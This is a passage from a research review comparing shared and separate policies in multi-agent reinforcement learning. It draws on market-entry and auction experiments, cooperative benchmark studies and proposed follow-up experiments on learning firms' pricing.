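A later experiment partly supports these findings. In *Price-Setting and Attainment of Equilibrium* (Collins, James and colleagues, 2017), groups of five played a market-entry game without information about earlier rounds. The experimenters also changed the market's capacity or entry cost during part of each session. Entry was volatile and cyclical. Collins and colleagues interpret this as slow movement towards a pure equilibrium, in line with Duffy and Hopkins, rather than deliberate randomising. The experiment isn't a direct replication, because participants had less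 information and a less stable market.

Collins and colleagues also let entrants set their own prices once they knew how many had entered. These groups reached the competitive outcome faster than groups in the ordinary entry game, where a fixed rule sets the price, so giving people control over prices doesn't necessarily make a market harder to learn.

### How these splits compare with the firms' split

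The three settings differ in what the learners choose and in how much each group earns:

| | Choice | Earnings of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Double auctions | Where to trade, and in one version whether to buy or sell | Unequal at any one time, but equal in the very long run |
| Market entry | Whether to enter | $8.20 for entrants and $8 for the others, once sorted |
| Firms in the 2024 simulation | How much to change price and output | Brusatin and colleagues report only the average |

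Traders and entrants can change roles with a single choice in any period, but a firm must cut its price several times in a row to start dumping. This makes it harder for a firm to discover that another group earns more. The firms also stopped exploring after training, so any inequality between their groups would last as long as their policies stayed the same. Among the traders, inequality between groups averaged out.

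The entry game suggests a test for whether the firms' groups are niches. In a pure equilibrium, entrants can earn more than players who stay out, but the gap can't exceed the amount each entrant would lose if one more player entered. In the experiment, the gap was $0.20, and a third entrant would have cost each of the two entrants $2. The same limit applies to dumping firms if price-taking firms earn a steady profit, because with a wider gap, a price-taking firm could gain by switching. An experimenter could check this by converting one price-taking firm to dumping without retraining any firms.

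### What a shared policy would probably do

In the auction model and the entry experiments, every learner has its own memory, so any claim about what would happen with a shared policy is an inference from the models, not an experimental result.

In the entry game, a shared policy without labels couldn't keep two players in and four out. If training moved it towards the symmetric equilibrium, each player would enter 22% of the time and average $8, only $0.07 less than with perfect sorting. With a shared policy chosen to maximise joint profit, each player would enter 11% of the time and average $8.12. That is more than with perfect sorting, because sorted players enter more often than is best for the group.

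A shared Q-table could do much worse if the players took the action with the highest value except when exploring. Suppose they ignore future profits, the learning rate is 0.1, and both actions have values close to $8. A player who explores by entering alone earns $10.20, which makes entering look better. In the next round all six enter and earn $0.20 each, and six updates cut the value of entering to about $4.50. Everyone then stays out until lone explorers have raised that value again. Total entry would swing between zero and six, even though the average payoff from staying out never changed.

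In the auction model, a shared policy that always picked one action would be useless, since everyone would buy, or everyone would sell, at the same market. A shared policy that randomised could work quite well. If 200 traders each chose a market 42% of the time, the number choosing it would average 84 and usually stay within about seven of that. Traders with a shared table would also be unlikely to undervalue an action because they had rarely tried it, since some of the 200 would try it in almost every period. They would probably stay homogeneous, like the traders who never forget, as long as each update was too small to make them all switch to the same action.

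Sharing a policy could even help when learners need to meet. Alorić and Sollich studied one buyer and one seller who choose between two markets and trade only if they pick the same one. At one market the buyer earns 0.7 and the seller 0.3, and at the other the payoffs are reversed. With separate memories, the two learned to meet reliably only when β was above 4.16. They would always meet if they shared a policy that always chose the same market.

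The 2024 firms are more like the players in the entry game, because a firm doesn't need another learning firm to sell. Suppose five of twenty firms should dump. If a shared policy gave each firm a one-in-four chance of dumping, between three and seven would do so about 80% of the time. The loss from missing five by one or two could be modest. But the firms in the test episodes didn't randomise, so firms sharing a table could stay in different roles only if they observed different things.

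## Benchmark tests of policy sharing in cooperative teams

Researchers who train teams of robots or game characters have compared shared and separate policies directly on many tasks. Team members all receive the same reward, so the results can't show what rival firms would earn, but they show when sharing helps agents learn. The researchers also tested several designs that Brusatin and colleagues did not try, which fall between one policy for all agents and a separate policy for each.

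### Why sharing became common

Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, trace parameter sharing to a 1993 paper by Ming Tan. Jayesh Gupta, Maxim Egorov and Mykel Kochenderfer helped popularise it for neural networks in 2017. Its main attraction is that the agents learn from their pooled experience.

Sharing also saves memory. In the five-a-side battles that Kim and colleagues simulated, five separate networks have 196,535 parameters in total, and one shared network the same size as each of these has a fifth as many. When the policy is shared, a larger team needs no extra networks, and a new member can use the trained policy immediately.

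The saving in computing time can be much smaller. In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) found that separate networks trained at 95% of the speed of a fully shared one.

### Interchangeable agents and parts of one robot

Kim and colleagues compared full sharing with no sharing on three standard benchmarks, training each arrangement five times:

| Benchmark | What the agents do | Better arrangement |
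|---|---|---|
| Level-based foraging | Three agents collect food on a grid | Full sharing |
| SMACv2 | Five units fight five enemies in the game StarCraft II | Full sharing |
| MaMuJoCo | Each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated robot | No sharing |

The paper shows these scores only as learning curves, so they show which arrangement did better more reliably than they show by how much.

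Kim and colleagues attribute the first two results to the agents' optimal policies being similar. Foragers all benefit from approaching nearby food, and fighters from shooting at the nearest enemy, so what one agent learns is useful to the others. A robot's front and hind legs, however, need different movements.

In the robot tasks, every agent observes the whole robot, so a shared network without labels receives the same input for the front legs as for the hind legs and has to give both the same commands. The same problem makes the XOR game unsolvable for a shared policy. No amount of data would have let the network produce the right behaviour, so the robot result doesn't show that pooling experience is harmful.

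### Enlarging the shared network

A label removes that restriction, but a labelled network can still do much worse than separate ones. Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a single learner whose task changes on a known schedule. The learner can use one network that receives the current phase as a label, or a separate network for each phase. The phases correspond to the agents in a team, although only one phase is active at a time.

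In their main task, the learner steers two airborne communication platforms over a square region 300 km wide. Each phase has two busy areas, and the reward depends mostly on how many users the platforms cover. Loussouarn and colleagues prove that a single policy with a phase label can represent any set of separate policies. With 20 phases of 500 steps each, however, the trained networks earned very different rewards, averaged over three runs:

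| Network | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| One labelled network, two hidden layers | 27.1 |
| The same, twice as wide | 24.3 |
| The same, four layers | 29.5 |
| The same, six layers | 29.0 |
| The same, eight layers | 23.3 |
| Shared layers with a separate output layer for each phase | 32.8 |
| Twenty separate networks | 42.3 |

Making the shared network wider or deeper closed little of the gap and sometimes lowered the reward. Loussouarn and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from training, not from what the network can represent.

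Loussouarn and colleagues looked for the cause in the *gradients*, the directions in which each phase would change the network's parameters. With two phases, the average similarity between a phase's own gradient and the combined update was 0.68, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With 20 phases it was 0.20. Unrelated gradients of equal size would give 0.71 and 0.22. The phases' gradients were therefore mostly unrelated, and the combined update made only a small part of the change that each phase's gradient would have made alone. The combined update opposed a phase's own gradient in at most 2% of cases, so the researchers call the problem *gradient dilution* rather than conflict. Two methods designed to reduce conflict raised the reward only from 25.5 to 28.9 and 28.1.

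Dilution can't be the whole explanation. If it merely slowed learning, more training should have closed much of the gap, but quadrupling the data raised the labelled network's reward only from 26.2 to 30.1. The separate networks reached 43.3 without the extra data. The version with separate output layers had similarly diluted gradients but earned a higher reward than the fully shared network.

The evidence doesn't fully rule out a shortage of capacity either. The proof assumes policies of unlimited complexity. By a rough count, the largest shared network in the table has six times as many parameters as the default one, while twenty separate networks together have nearly twenty times as many. Loussouarn and colleagues also trained a single network to imitate the successful separate ones, which removes the need to discover good behaviour. It earned only 13.0, and a larger one earned 27.7. Imitation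 could have failed because of poor training, but the improvement with size suggests that capacity may matter. The safest conclusion is that moderately enlarging the shared network doesn't solve the problem.

### Similar tasks and scarce data

A simpler task shows how the best arrangement depends on how much the phases differ. The learner swings a pendulum to a target angle, which changes from phase to phase. Loussouarn and colleagues varied the distance between targets, keeping ten phases and a total of five million training steps. Each separate network therefore got half a million. Rewards are negative, and values closer to zero are better:

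| Distance between targets | One labelled network | Separate output layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.37 | −2.79 | −6.01 |
| A quarter of the maximum | −2.19 | −2.59 | −5.11 |
| Half | −3.98 | −3.84 | −3.98 |
| Three quarters | −2.67 | −2.69 | −2.61 |
| Maximum | −1.69 | −1.64 | −1.60 |

These are averages over five runs. They are comparable only within a row, because moving the targets also changes how hard they are to reach.

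When the targets were identical, ten networks each had to learn the same skill separately, and none had enough data. When Loussouarn and colleagues gave each of them two million steps, they matched the shared network. The large gap in the first row therefore came from dividing the data. In the last row, the separate networks did better by a much smaller margin, even though each had less data.

Phase length can also reverse the ranking. With phases of only 100 steps, the labelled network earned 31.8 in the platform task and the separate networks earned 20.9. A platform may need 100 steps to cross the region, so its position at the end of one phase matters a great deal in the next. The separate networks trained on single phases with fresh starting positions and never learned to prepare for the following one.

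### A small difference in RNA design

Sharing sometimes matters very little. Hu, Luo and Li (2026), in *CocoRNA*, trained four agents to design RNA, a molecule that folds into a shape determined by its sequence of bases. The agents divide the sequence between them and receive a common reward for approaching a target shape. The test set contained 650 shapes:

| How the agents divide the work | Solved with separate policies | Solved with a shared policy |
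|---|---|---|
| By position in the sequence | 636 (97.8%) | 622 (95.7%) |
| By type of structure | 629 (96.8%) | 621 (95.5%) |

The 14-shape difference in the first row is probably not due to chance, since the standard version with separate policies averaged 635.4 solved shapes over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.6. But the difference is small compared with the effect of other design choices. For instance, using two agents instead of four reduced the number to 601.

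The agents in *CocoRNA* see different parts of the molecule, so a shared policy can give them different actions without agent labels. The rules of base pairing are also the same everywhere in the sequence, so the agents have much to learn in common. Both facts may explain why sharing did so little harm.

### Identity labels

Labelling the agents takes less computation than any other way of letting a shared policy treat them differently. In the speed test by Hu, Pu and colleagues, a labelled network trained at 99% of the speed of an unlabelled one.

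*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared agents with and without labels on a grid where all of them must reach the same goal, using 50 random seeds for each setting. With labels, the agents coordinated reliably on small grids with few agents, but learning became unstable as the grid grew or became more crowded. Without labels, learning errors stayed low and steady, but the agents no longer coordinated reliably, even on small grids with few agents. Stable learning is therefore weak evidence that a shared policy has learned good behaviour.

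A network can also fail to use its label. Loussouarn and colleagues tested this in a maze with ten phases by adding random numbers to the learner's observations. Adding 128 of them reduced the labelled network's reward from 0.142 to 0.063. With a separate output layer for each phase, the reward hardly changed, going from 0.098 to 0.097. In that design the phase directly selects the output layer, so the phase can't go unused. The drawback is that each output layer learns only from its own phase.

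### Grouping agents by measured difference

Another compromise is to give each group of similar agents its own policy. Filippos Christianos and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2021, called selective parameter sharing (SePS). It works in three steps:

1. The agents act for a while, and the programmer records what each one observes, does and receives.
2. A neural network learns to summarise each agent as a short list of numbers.
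3. A clustering method puts agents with similar summaries in the same group, and each group trains one shared policy.

When five agents share a policy, it trains on five times as much data as a separate policy would. However, the programmer must choose the number of groups, and SePS assigns agents to them using early data. Kim and colleagues found that SePS did poorly in foraging and StarCraft, and they attribute this to its reliance on early data. Its results varied across the robot tasks.

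Hu, Pu and colleagues designed HetDPS, first released in 2025, to keep revising the groups. It measures the difference between agents *i* and *j* as

$$d_{ij}=\int D\big[F_i(\cdot\mid x),\,F_j(\cdot\mid x)\big]\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here *F* is the distribution of what happens to an agent in a given situation, for example which observation and reward follow a given state and action. *D* is the distance between two such distributions, and *p*(*x*) gives more weight to situations that occur often. A neural network estimates these distributions from training data.

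At regular intervals, HetDPS recalculates the distances and regroups the agents, using a clustering method that also determines the number of groups. It then matches each new group to the old group that shares the most members with it, so that agents keep most of what they have learned. If a group splits, each part starts with a copy of the old group's network. If two groups merge, HetDPS combines their networks, for instance by averaging the parameters.

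According to Hu, Pu and colleagues, HetDPS matched or beat the alternatives in every task they tried, with the same settings throughout. It trained at 71% of the speed of full sharing. The groups it found depended on more than the agents' built-in abilities. The agents tended towards a common policy in an easy StarCraft battle with three types of unit, but in a harder battle with the same units, the measured differences between agents closely matched the types. Some identical units also came to differ as they took on different roles.

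Splitting a group by copying its network can lower reward. In the platform task, Loussouarn and colleagues started all 20 separate networks from one pretrained network that had no phase label, keeping the total amount of training the same. The networks' reward fell from 46.4 to 13.4. The same approach often helped in the maze, so behavior inherited from a common starting point can help or hurt.

### Masks over one network

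Masks keep a single network but let each agent use it differently. Kaleidoscope, which Xinran Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each agent its own mask over the network's individual connections. *Prism* makes the masks much smaller by splitting each layer into patterns, each with its own strength. All agents share the patterns, but each agent adjusts the strengths of some of them.

Each agent makes the adjustment using thresholds it learns during training. If a pattern's strength is 0.8 of the maximum, an agent with a threshold of 0.3 multiplies that strength by 0.5, and an agent with a threshold of 0.9 switches the pattern off.

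The saving is large. For one layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs and a team of 20 agents, the formulas that Kim and colleagues give lead to these totals:

| Design | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| One shared layer | 4,096 |
| *Prism* | 9,536 |
| Twenty separate layers | 81,920 |
| One shared layer with a mask over every connection for each agent | 86,016 |

Masks over every connection therefore take up slightly more memory than separate networks. Their advantage has to come from pooled experience.

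*Prism* matched or beat the other designs in most tasks, both where full sharing did well and where it did badly. *Prism* and HetDPS were each tested by their own inventors, so their reported advantages over competing methods deserve some caution. The inventors had less reason to favor either side when comparing full sharing with no sharing.

*Prism* also adds a bonus to the training objective that rewards differences between agents' masks. Without this bonus, performance on the robot tasks fell substantially. The bonus is reasonable for a team that needs variety, but it would spoil a test of whether firms form strategic groups on their own, because the programmer would be rewarding them for forming groups.

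### What carries over to firms

In all these tasks, a higher score means that the agents do their job better. A team that collects more food, for example, has not taken it from anyone else. Higher joint profit among learning firms is harder to interpret, because it may come from customers or rule-based firms. Poor learning lowers a team's score, but it can raise competing firms' profits if it keeps them from discovering that they could undercut one another.

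The finding about similar tasks applies better to firms, except that whether sharing suits them depends on how alike their best strategies are, not how alike the firms are. Foragers are interchangeable and do well by behaving alike, but equally interchangeable firms can do better by behaving differently, as in the Volume and Niche game. Specialising is also easier in the robot tasks than in a market, because a hind leg has a fixed role from the start, whereas identical firms first have to work out which role each will take.

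Gradient dilution probably doesn't explain why firms earn low profits under Brusatin and colleagues' shared policy. It arises because all the agents' updates change the same network parameters, whereas an update to a Q-table changes only one entry. Updates from a firm that has learned to charge a high price therefore don't change the entries for low-priced firms.

The firms' results look more unusual beside these benchmarks, because their separate policies earned more than a shared policy despite receiving a twentieth of the updates. In the pendulum task, separate networks with a tenth of the data did far worse than a shared network when their tasks were identical and slightly better when their tasks differed most. The firms might therefore have had different roles to learn, or they might have learned badly and earned more as a result.

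Measuring each policy's skill separately from joint profit could help distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could give each trained policy to one firm in a market with 99 rule-based firms and record that firm's profit. If the separately trained dumping policies earn more than the shared policy even there, they have learned to exploit rule-based firms better. If the shared policy earns as much as they do when it is the only learner, but less when several firms are learning, the difference comes from how the learning firms affect one another. A policy adapted to a niche might do badly as the only learner, so the test is most informative for markets with two or three learners, where niches matter least.

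### The missing experiment with firms

The most useful next experiment is grouped sharing with equal data for each policy. It would extend the earlier test with three random labels to other numbers of groups. Brusatin and colleagues tried only the two extremes, one table and twenty:

| Tables | Firms per table | Updates per table each period, using all experience | Updates per table each period, using one random firm per group |
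|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule in the last column gives every table the same number of updates, and the twentyfold longer training suggested earlier would raise that number to the shared table's original ten million. Both are necessary because, as the pendulum task shows, a ranking found with little data can disappear with more.

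The programmer should assign firms to groups at random and keep the groups fixed. Methods such as SePS and HetDPS look for differences between agents, but firms that start out identical give them little to find. Random groups also ensure that any differences between tables come from learning. The possible results point to different explanations:

| How joint profit changes with the number of tables | Most likely explanation |
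|---|---|
| It jumps at two or four tables, then levels off | Firms gain from having a few different roles |
| It rises mainly between four and twenty tables | Firms gain from learning alone |
| It barely changes once every table has equal data | The original gap came from unequal updates |

A test of labelled sharing would compare one neural network without labels, one with labels, and twenty separate networks. The two shared networks learn from the same amount of experience, so comparing them would show the value of letting agents behave differently. Comparing the labelled network with the separate ones would show the effect of pooling experience.

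Equal data is harder to define here. If the labelled network receives as much data as one separate network, each firm contributes only a twentieth of that data. If each firm contributes as much as it would to a separate network, the labelled network receives twenty times as much. Running both versions would show whether the choice affects the results.

Low profits among labelled firms would not prove that firms gain nothing from different roles, because the network might not have learned to use the labels. The firms observe only two numbers, so the network is less likely to fail to use a label than in the maze with 128 random inputs, but this is still worth checking. A simplified form of the HetDPS distance would measure how often any two firms' policies choose different actions given the same market observations. A distance of 0 would mean that the label has no effect on behaviour, and 0.3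 would mean that the two firms act differently in 30% of the situations they meet. The measure could also help identify strategic groups among separately trained firms.
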